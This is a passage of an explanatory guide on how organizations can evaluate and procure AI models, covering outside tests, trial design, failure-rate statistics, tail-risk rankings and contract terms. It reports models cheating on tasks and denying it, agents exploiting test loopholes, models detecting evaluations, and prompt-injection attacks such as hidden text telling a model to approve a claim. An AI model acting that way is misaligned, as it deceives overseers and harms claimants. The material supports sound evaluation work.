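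The ranking of models also depends on which risk is tested. Gray Swan separately tested indirect prompt injection, using hidden instructions like those in the attacks on Claude described earlier. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest models were among the hardest to attack, though they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably care more about this result than about cheating.

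As with the attacks on Claude, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. If the 15 attacks on Nemotron were independent and equally effective, the 94.3% success rate would correspond to about 17% for a single attack. Gray Swan's headline figures for chemical and biological misuse are for one attempt, so comparing them directly with the 15-attempt figures would make the defences against misuse look better than they are.

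Cheating rates also vary between tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A buyer therefore can't treat 0.8% as a fixed property of a model. The finding is still consistent with Gray Swan's low scores for newer models, since a model that cheats once in a hundred runs has still cheated.

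Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no sign that this influenced a ranking led by OpenAI's models, but a buyer should know about it. The firm publishes results for each model and environment. It keeps the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to check the test.

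### Who pays the tester

Most testers depend in some way on the companies they test. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is unusually open about this. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money directly from developers and had done no paid evaluations.

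Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from a group of testers called the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring a competitor from controlling them. He also objects that it can't address developers' power to deny future access to testers who publish harsh reports. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asks whether the outside evaluations that Anthropic allows will amount to meaningful oversight.

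These are good reasons to ask who paid for a result and who could have stopped its publication. Outside tests are still worth considering, since the usual alternative is an account from the vendor, which has an even larger conflict of interest. Access is also less of a problem when tests like Gray Swan's and Artificial Analysis's use models anyone can buy, and more serious when the tester needs to see an unreleased model or the developer's internal systems.

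Six American companies have promised to pay for outside audits. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

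Buyers shouldn't expect much from this yet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and no date has been published for showing customers the findings. If the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own controls, the result will be closer to a SOC 2 report than to a test of the model. The six don't include Microsoft and Amazon, which sell many organizations their access to models, or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Still, a large customer could ask any of the six for the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and a copy of the conclusions, and make a contract depend on the reply.

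### How to run a trial

A buyer's own trial has an advantage over all of these tests, because the buyer can try the models on the work it wants done. Suppose three models have passed the benefits office's other checks, and the office wants to know which of them can draft letters with an error rate below its cap of 0.2%.

The office first draws a random sample of last year's cases, so that common and uncommon letters appear about as often as they do in practice. It then collects a second set of rare cases in which a mistake would do serious damage, such as a demand for repayment sent to someone who owes nothing. It should report the two sets separately, because including the hard cases would inflate the overall error rate. Before sending any files to a vendor, the office has to remove personal details or get legal clearance to share them.

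Next, experienced staff write down what each letter must get right and what counts as a failure. This is slow but valuable because colleagues often disagree. One may count a missing phone number as an error, while another cares only about the amount and the deadline. The office can share a small practice set with the vendors so they can adjust their instructions to the model. It keeps the rest secret, as OMB's memo on buying AI requires of federal agencies in independent evaluations.

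All three models then receive the same cases, through the hosts and with the settings the office would use after buying. An ordinary customer account is safer for this, since a vendor that knows about the trial could give it special attention. Before grading, someone removes the models' names, puts the letters into a common format and shuffles them, so that graders can't favour a brand they like. The pile should also include letters that staff wrote, to show how often the current process fails. Two people grade some of the letters independently to check that they apply the rules the same way.

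An AI model can do some of the grading, but the office should first compare the model's marks with those of office staff on a sample, much as Jackson and colleagues did when they chose their grader. The office should also avoid using any of the three competitors as the grader.

The office sets the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and records who may change it. If the best model then misses the mark with an error rate of 0.4%, a manager who wants it anyway has to ask openly for an exception. The pass mark should also limit refusals and unfinished letters. The office has to test enough letters to show that a model meets the mark, because even a perfect score on 200 letters can't establish an error rate as low as 0.2%.

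If someone might attack the system, the office should test it with attacks as well as ordinary cases. The attacks should target the whole product the office plans to use, including the filters, the database connection and the permissions it has granted. A tester could hide text in a claimant's scanned document telling the model to approve the claim or include another person's address in the reply. Because one failed attack proves little, testers should vary the wording and try many times.

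Graders also have to check how an agent did the work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider loopholes in their tasks, because models may have learned to exploit them during training. A buyer that checks only whether the disk has free space would pass an agent that made room by deleting another team's file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort recurring flaws in well-known agent benchmarks into eight types in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and provide a checklist for designers. They argue that designers must make benchmarks secure from the start. A buyer that builds its own test can easily make the same mistakes, such as leaving the correct answers in a folder the agent can open.

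The computing for a buyer's own trial usually costs little. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts the average cost of a task in its main index at $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon at its highest tested setting. Many of those tasks involve long coding or research work. At that price, running 300 tasks on each of three models would cost about $5,800, and letters would be much cheaper. The larger expense is the time of staff who know the rules well enough to grade the results. A small city may not be able to spare those staff to test a $20 subscription, and it probably shouldn't do so for low-risk uses.

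A trial can also be biased if the department that wants the model picks the cases, because it may choose straightforward ones. It is safest for someone outside that department to draw the sample and keep the grading key. Finally, the winning model can draft letters alongside staff for a few weeks without sending any. This tests it on new cases that nobody selected, and it risks some wasted work but no harm to claimants.

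### Testing in government and hospitals

A US government platform could spread some of this cost. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) launched USAi, a free service that lets federal employees try models for chat, coding and summarizing documents. GSA presented it partly as a way to explore models before buying them. Dashboards show agencies how staff use the models, but heavy use isn't evidence that the answers are accurate.

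In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement on testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help agencies develop ways to measure performance and security in real work on the platform, before and after deployment. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, adds that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks, run hands-on tests and help write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

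This is a sensible division of labour, since agencies told GAO that they lacked the experts to do such work alone. But neither agency appears to have published any results by early December 2026. The announcements don't mention a pass mark, and they strongly emphasize adopting AI faster. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* notes that GSA also runs OneGov, which offers agencies leading models at competitive prices. GSA therefore both helps to test models and promotes their purchase. Publishing the tests, including the bad results, would be the simplest way for GSA to show that promoting models doesn't affect how it tests them.

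Some of the best figures on how many buyers test locally come from American hospitals. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of deteriorating, and most of those hospitals got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to make these checks.

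The US health department's figures for 2024 are higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Testing may have become more common, but both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals, and a hospital could count a quick check of one model. Most of these tools were not foundation models. They usually predict a single outcome, which the hospital can later compare with what happened to the patient. Checking a model that writes free text is harder, so the share of buyers who do it properly is probably lower, especially outside medicine.

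### Results that go out of date

All of this evidence can go out of date quickly. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on a new version of its main index. Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day, and by November 17 Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google alone released four models in seven weeks.

An update can also make a model worse at a particular job. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, the model's overall score rose by two points, but its score on a test of answering questions about software fell by 14 points because the new version was more likely to leave out key facts. A customer that accepted the update because of the overall score could have given its programmers a worse assistant.

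Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 59 on its index of coding agents in October and 55 in November, while Opus 5.5 went from 62 to 58. Two competitors' models are unlikely to have declined equally, so the index most likely changed. A buyer that sets a minimum score in a request for proposals therefore has to name the version of the test.

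Buyers can deal with most of this by keeping their test set and rerunning it whenever the model, host or instructions change, if the contract allows it. The second run costs much less than the first because the cases and grading rules already exist. The office has to replace any cases that a change in the benefit rules has made outdated, and any it has shown to a vendor.

Models that can tell when they are being tested are harder to deal with. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in it, but a model that is careful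 only when it thinks it is being tested would get a misleadingly good score.

Standard safety tests are probably the most exposed to this problem, because few real users write prompts like the ones in those tests. The benefits office's own tests are less exposed because they use real case files in the usual format, with the usual gaps and spelling mistakes. The best protection is to keep checking the model after the purchase. If staff grade a random sample of live letters every month, there is no separate test for the model to detect.

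## Comparing models by risk with statistics

A buyer has to predict from a trial how a model will perform after the purchase. If the benefits office tests 200 letters and finds no mistakes, the model may be very reliable, or the result may be due to luck. The office can use statistics to work out how far luck could explain the result. This takes a few lines of algebra for a simple failure rate, but comparing models by how bad their failures are takes more data and more judgement.

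### How many clean runs prove a low failure rate

Suppose a model fails at a true rate p, and the result of one run has no effect on the others. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

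p ≈ 3/n.

A buyer therefore needs about 300 clean runs to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time. With 200 clean letters, the office can show only that the failure rate is below 1.5%, which is more than seven times its cap of 0.2%. To show that a model meets the cap, the office needs about 1,500 clean letters, and each mistake in the test increases the number of letters needed.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.2% |
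|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 3,100 |

The office has to fix the number of letters in advance, because adding letters until the bound drops below the cap gives a bad model many chances to pass. A good model can also fail. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the cap, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 letters without a mistake. Such a model would be more likely to pass a larger test that tolerates a few mistakes, but staff would have more letters to grade.

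Testing several models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on when a model should answer or abstain, describes a standard correction. The procedure tests 20 candidate settings and divides the permitted chance of error by 20. A candidate passes only if the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact version of the upper bound, is below the limit. If none passes, the system abstains, just as a buyer can decide to buy nothing. An office that tests three models and wants to keep the overall chance of error at 5% would divide by three. Each model would then need about 2,050 clean letters instead of 1,500.

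### How many runs tell two models apart

Often the buyer's question is which of two models fails less. Models A and B in the earlier example failed 4% and 1% of the time. If those are the true rates and the buyer runs each model n times, the gap it observes will vary around 3 percentage points. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.99)/n] = √(0.0483/n).

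By convention, the buyer declares a difference only when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The buyer also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference, usually 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors past the bar, or 2.8 in all:

0.03 = 2.8 × √(0.0483/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.0483/0.03² ≈ 421.

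A slightly more exact formula gives 424, so the buyer should plan on about 425 runs per model.

The number of runs needed rises steeply as the gap between failure rates shrinks. Distinguishing B from C, which failed 0.5% of the time, takes about 4,700 runs of each model, and distinguishing a rate of 1.9% from one of 2.1% takes about 77,000 of each. A buyer who finds no significant difference in a few hundred results has therefore learned very little about whether two models that rarely fail are equally safe.

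Giving both models the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because the buyer only has to look at those where only one model failed. If A fails on every case that B fails on, plus some others, about 260 shared cases are enough. If their failures are unrelated, sharing cases doesn't reduce the number needed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this kind of analysis for people who test language models and recommends ways to run and report evaluations with less statistical noise. A buyer can apply the same standard to vendors. A vendor who reports a 1% failure rate from 100 runs saw one failure, and the upper bound on the true rate is about 4.7%.

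### Repeated runs and new cases

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs, and buyers can easily break that assumption. Suppose the office generates ten letters from each of 30 case files. It has 300 letters, but a model that understands a file correctly the first time will probably do so again. A common approximation for the number of independent results is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 letters are worth about 55. A clean record then puts the upper bound near 5.5% instead of 1%.

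NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report written partly for procurers, distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the test questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test might happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Buyers nearly always want to know generalized accuracy, because they will use the model on new inputs.

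NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared methods of calculating margins of error. One method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It gives narrower margins if its assumptions hold, and it separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. They tended to get each word problem about simple tables consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same question varied more when they had to judge whether arguments were logically valid. A buyer could deal with the first pattern by not using the model for the kinds of case it gets wrong. That wouldn't work for the second pattern, because the model could get the same case right one day and wrong the next.

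Repeating the same request is worthwhile when a single bad answer would do serious damage. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without trying to get around their safety training. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B's share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

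An AI judge graded these answers, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then in 10,000 tries per request it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even with a perfectly safe model. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, so the differences between models are probably real. But a buyer should be wary of any "at least one failure in 10,000 tries" result unless someone has checked the failures by hand.

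Angell and colleagues also found that a method called importance sampling can measure rare failures with fewer samples. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, then correct for the adjustment. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so a buyer could use it on an open-weight model but not on one available only through an ordinary API. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one customer's wording is little help in predicting the risk from another's.

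### Why averages mislead

A failure rate counts all failures equally. When some are much worse than others, the buyer can give each result a loss, in money or severity points, and compare the models' losses. The average loss can hide the risk the buyer cares about most.

Suppose two new models, D and E, both cause an average loss of 1 per case. D causes a loss of 1 every time, while E causes no loss in 98 cases out of 100 and a loss of 50 in the other two. If the losses are small sums that the organization itself pays, it may have no reason to prefer either model. But if each loss falls on a different claimant, D causes every claimant a minor nuisance, while E does serious harm to 2,000 in every 100,000 and none to the rest.

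Tail value at risk, also called conditional value at risk, shows this difference because it averages only the worst results. Of 100 results from E, the worst five are 50, 50, 0, 0 and 0, which average 20. The worst five results from D average 1.

The general formula uses quantiles. Nitsure and colleagues define outcomes so that larger is better, which makes a loss of 50 an outcome of −50. If Q(t) is the outcome that a share t of results fall at or below, the tail value at risk for the worst share p is

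TVaR(p) = (1/p) × ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt.

For E, Q(t) is −50 up to t = 0.02 and 0 after that, so TVaR(0.05) = (0.02 × −50)/0.05 = −20. For D, TVaR(0.05) is −1.

The choice of 5% is arbitrary, and a different share could give a different winner. Stochastic dominance avoids choosing by comparing the models at every share. Model X dominates model Y at first order if

Qₓ(p) ≥ Qᵧ(p) for every p between 0 and 1.

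X is at least as good as the alternative at every percentile, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer it. Neither D nor E meets this condition against the other, because D's outcome is better at the 1st percentile (−1 versus −50) and E's is better at the 50th (0 versus −1).

Second-order dominance compares running totals from the worst outcome upwards:

∫₀ᵖ Qₓ(t) dt ≥ ∫₀ᵖ Qᵧ(t) dt for every p.

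Dividing both sides by p shows that this condition is equivalent to having a tail value at risk at least as good for every share p. D's total is −p, while E's is −50p up to p = 0.02 and −1 after that. D's total is never below E's, so D dominates E at second order. Anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before, should prefer D or be indifferent.

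This conclusion is strong but fragile. If E's rare loss were 40 instead of 50, E's average loss would be 0.8. D would then have the worse total at p = 1 and would no longer dominate, even though the worst 5% of E's losses would still average 16, compared with 1 for D. Second-order dominance can never favour a model with a worse average, however much safer its tail. A buyer willing to accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid rare, very large ones would do better to cap the tail value at risk.

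The more familiar standard deviation is a poor substitute because it counts unexpectedly good results as risk. Suppose one model saves nothing, while another saves $10 in a tenth of cases and nothing in the rest. The second model is never worse than the first. But its average saving is $1 and its standard deviation is $3, so a score of average minus standard deviation gives it −$2, below the first model's $0.

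### From many metrics to one ranking

Real tests measure several things at once, and no model is best at all of them. Nitsure and colleagues use such results to rank models in four steps.

They begin by combining the metrics into what they call a portfolio. For each metric, they pool the scores of all the models and replace each score by its percentile in the pool. They then multiply the percentiles for each answer together, raising each to a power that reflects the metric's importance:

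R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F_N^λ_N, with the weights λ adding up to 1.

With equal weights, an answer at the 90th percentile on one metric and the 10th on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5, so with this method a high score on one metric compensates less for a low score on another.

They next compare each pair of models on the portfolio. Complete dominance is rare in real data, so they measure how far each model falls short of it. For first order, they square the gap between the two quantile curves at every percentile. A model's shortfall is the share of the total that comes from percentiles where its rival is ahead. For D against E, E is ahead by 1 at 98% of percentiles, which contributes 0.98, and D is ahead by 49 at the other 2%, which contributes 48.02. D's shortfall is 0.98/49, or 2%, so D comes close to dominating E even though E does better most of the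 time. For second order, they do the same with the running totals. A model's relative score is its average shortfall against all its rivals, and the lowest score is best.

The third step uses a method called the bootstrap to check whether chance could explain a difference. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the scores. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the scores shows how uncertain they are. The bootstrap works well for ordinary variation, but it can't produce a failure that the test never found. If a buyer runs E 100 times, there is about a 13% chance that no loss appears. Every redrawn set would then also contain no losses, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty. The 3/n rule would correctly show that the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

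Finally, they test every pair of models, using a stricter standard to account for the number of comparisons, and rank each model by how many pairs it wins.

The results are dated, since they cover models that almost nobody would buy today. The paper first tested how far 12 models drifted from instructions, using 5,000 test items and eight automatic metrics that mostly compared each answer with an expected one. Open Assistant ranked first under every method. Flan-T5 ranked last under the second-order test but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats its rivals. Win rates don't reflect how badly a model loses, and Flan-T5 had a long tail of very poor answers.

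The researchers checked the ranking against one based on ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers. The Kendall tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.7 and 0.75, so the rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs. This agreement is decent, but it is with another AI model's judgements rather than people's.

The toxicity test used five open-weight models and about 200,000 completions from each. Over all prompts, MosaicML's MPT 30b ranked first and Llama 2 70b last. But when the researchers looked only at toxic prompts and graded each prompt together with its completion, Llama 2 70b ranked first and MPT fourth. The first- and second-order tests mostly gave the same order. In this experiment, the choice of prompts and of what to grade affected the ranking much more than the choice of dominance test.

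### Later work on tail risk

The portfolio can lose information about failures that happen together. Suppose two models each get the amount wrong in 1% of letters and use the wrong address in 1%, so they score the same on each metric. One model makes both mistakes in the same letters, so a stranger learns a false figure about a claimant's debt, while the other never makes both in one letter.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to keep such connections. In this version, X dominates Y if the two models' results can be paired so that X's is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The method searches for the pairing with the smallest violations, using smoothing to keep the calculation manageable. On the same 12 models, with nine metrics, its ranking agreed with ChatGPT's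 more closely than the portfolio ranking did. However, it extends only first-order dominance, so buyers can't yet use it to account for joint failures while focusing on the worst cases. The paper leaves a version for risk-averse buyers to future work.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) apply tail value at risk to social harm in *SHARP*. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and a formula combined the scores so that problems in several categories raised the total sharply. They propose applying the capped choice described earlier to the tail, so that a buyer rules out any model whose average score on the worst 5% of prompts exceeds a chosen cap.

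Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail risk, at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, at 8.40. A cap of 4 would admit five of the 11 models. But these scores have no natural unit, so a buyer would struggle to explain why the cap should be 4 and not 5.

The paper's results are weak evidence for its claim that averages hide tail risk. Ranking the 11 models by average risk gives the same order as ranking them by tail risk, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap second and third place. Averages can mislead, as they do with D and E, but models that often give slightly harmful answers may also tend to give very harmful ones. If so, a buyer with little data could rank models by average risk and get nearly the same order. The buyer would still need the tail figures to judge how bad the worst cases are.

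Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models they graded. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and hid the models' names, but the top-ranked model still helped grade its own responses. They warn that a low score may come from refusals. They sensibly recommend grouping models into tiers when their margins of error overlap, and choosing within a tier by other criteria.

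### What the rankings take for granted

A ranking only applies to the kind of prompts used in the test. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) analysed people's preferences between models' answers and found that rankings depended heavily on the length and subject of the prompt. It advises against committing to an order that the data don't support. The toxicity results above also suggest that rankings depend on the prompts, so a buyer should be reluctant to rely on a ranking based on someone else's.

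The metrics also have to measure the harm. BLEU, one of the metrics in the instruction test, compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. A letter that gives the wrong appeal deadline but is otherwise perfect would score very well. More sophisticated statistics can't correct this, and may make a poor metric seem more rigorous than it is.

The portfolio is also a poor guide to disasters, because percentiles record the order of the answers but not the distance between them. If the two worst letters in a pool of thousands wrongly demand $50 and $50,000, they get almost the same score. The tail of the portfolio therefore shows how often a model's answers rank near the bottom, not how much damage they do. A buyer who can justify a scale of losses should apply the dominance test to the losses. If the only possible results are pass and fail, the buyer doesn't need the test,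 because the model with the lower failure rate always dominates.

The significance tests also assume that results are independent, but testers usually give every model the same prompts, and the toxicity test drew ten completions from each prompt. Nitsure and colleagues provide a correction for models that share test data. A buyer who ignores both kinds of dependence may get margins of error that are too wide or too narrow. Resampling whole test cases, keeping all the models' answers to each case together, corrects most of this error.

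Somebody also has to choose the weights. With equal weights, an answer at the 90th percentile for usefulness and the 40th for safety scores 0.6, the same as an answer at the 60th percentile for both. Any extra weight on safety puts the second answer ahead. The method applies weights more carefully than a committee adding up points, but it doesn't determine what they should be. A buyer should rerun the ranking with several plausible sets of weights and, if the winner changes, treat the result as a tie.

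### Ranking a model and certifying it

In practice, few buyers could make these comparisons, because they lack graded results and people who know how to interpret them. A city that can't spare staff to read a model card is unlikely to run 1,000 bootstraps. Computing time isn't the obstacle, since Nitsure and colleagues ran all their tests on 12 models and 5,000 items in under 18 seconds.

The objection is much stronger when a buyer needs to certify that a model meets an absolute limit than when the buyer only wants to rank models. A few hundred shared cases and an imperfect grader can be enough for ranking. If the grader misses half of every model's failures, A appears to fail 2% of the time and B 0.5%, so B still ranks ahead of A. But the same grader would make a model with a 0.4% error rate appear to meet the office's 0.2% cap, and comparing it with other models would not reveal the mistake.

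Choosing the best model and certifying its risk also require different samples. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) studies how to pick the best of several models when people can grade only a few answers. One method it compares selects the questions that best distinguish the candidates. This reduces grading, but those questions are not a random sample of the buyer's work, so the buyer can't use the failure rate on them to certify a model's risk.

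A buyer can save a lot of effort by ranking the models first and certifying only the winner. At five minutes a letter, grading 425 letters from each of three models would take the benefits office about 106 hours. Grading 1,500 new letters from the winner would take another 125. The second set has to be new because the winner probably did well on the first partly by luck. If the office can't complete the second stage, it can still choose the best of the three, but it shouldn't claim that the model meets the cap. It could have staff check every letter before it goes out and count the mistakes until it has enough results to certify the model.

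Official guidance supports parts of this approach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was published by NAAIMES, a network that began as a group of government AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to work out in advance how many items they need, repeat each item, report margins of error, and use worst-case statistics when they assess risk. They should also adjust prompts on one set of items and report results from another. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, though it notes that the size of each set usually matters more than the percentage. At that share, a buyer with 1,000 cases would have 200 to 300 for the final test, barely enough to show a failure rate below 1%, so a buyer trying to certify a low rate should reserve far more.

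The document mostly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how likely models are to misbehave, attacks on their safeguards, and how to interpret results. Buyers worried about risk need the most help with these topics.

NIST has also been writing guidance with buyers in mind. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of a draft, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST also asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in a comment period that closed on October 6. The framework presents a four-stage method for building a test around an organization's own goals, which is closer to what the benefits office needs than automated benchmarks are.

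Dominance tests have less official support. NAAIMES doesn't mention them, and neither Nitsure and colleagues nor Rioux and colleagues name a buyer that has used one to choose a model. Both papers tested the method on public datasets, so they can't show whether it would lead to better purchases. For now, most buyers would gain more from a larger random sample and an accurate margin of error. Buyers who grade failures by severity can do the most useful part of the method in a spreadsheet by sorting each model's losses and averaging the worst 5%.

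## Contract terms that cover what tests cannot

A trial can show the benefits office how many letters a model got wrong last month, but not whether the vendor will replace the model in the spring or who will pay if a wrong letter leads to a lawsuit. Buyers can deal with such risks in the contract, which can shift losses to the vendor, limit what the vendor does with data, require it to report changes and incidents, and let the buyer test the product, suspend its use or end the agreement. These terms can shorten failures and settle who bears the cost, though they don't make the model more accurate.

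### Who pays for a failure

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of event, usually a claim by an outsider. The large developers give paying business customers an indemnity for intellectual property. Under the business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025, the developer defends a customer against claims that the model's training data or outputs infringed a copyright. A customer can't test for this risk because it doesn't know what is in the training data. The protection has conditions, and a customer of OpenAI or Microsoft can lose it by turning off the relevant filters.

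The same terms give the customer very little protection against wrong answers. They generally cap the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and disclaim any promise that the answers are accurate. If the benefits office pays $20,000 a year and a batch of wrong letters costs it $500,000 to put right, it can recover at most 4% of the loss, even if it proves a breach of contract. It may not be able to prove one, since the developer never promised correct letters. Buyers who put a price on errors, as Zellinger and Thomson recommend, should therefore lower that price very little to account for the protection in a standard contract.

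### What ordinary customers get

A customer that accepts the standard terms still gets some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and a customer that pays by usage can usually leave at any time.

Customers also get notice before a developer retires a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for technology managers, reports that Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. That gave customers 61 days to compare it with the recommended successor. But OpenAI planned to shut down its testing service also on November 30, so a customer that had built its tests there might have had to rebuild them while changing models.

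Standard terms offer less protection against changes made without renaming the model, such as a new filter, and less help with moving to a competitor. A large buyer can negotiate over these, and often over a higher liability cap for lost data, but it usually has to offer something in return, such as a long commitment. An organization that signs one of Anthropic's multi-year contracts, which the customer can't cancel, should at least ask for the right to leave if the model falls below an agreed score on the organization's own test. A small customer is unlikely to get that, and is probably better off paying for what it uses so that it stays free to leave.

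### What the General Services Administration asked for

The fullest public example of a buyer using its bargaining power is clause 552.239-7001 in the purchasing regulation of the General Services Administration (GSA). Agencies across the US government buy through contracts GSA has negotiated, so vendors have a strong reason to accept its terms. GSA released drafts of the clause in March and June 2026, and the final text took effect on October 19.

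The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most demanding. It would have licensed the government to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor might therefore have had to remove filters and lift its usage rules, but could have left in place the refusals that the model learned in training. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* relates the draft to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a similar demand.

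A licence like this moves the decision about acceptable uses from the developer to the agency, but it doesn't protect the agency from an unsafe model. The agency may know its own work better than the developer does, but it has usually done far less testing of what the model can do.

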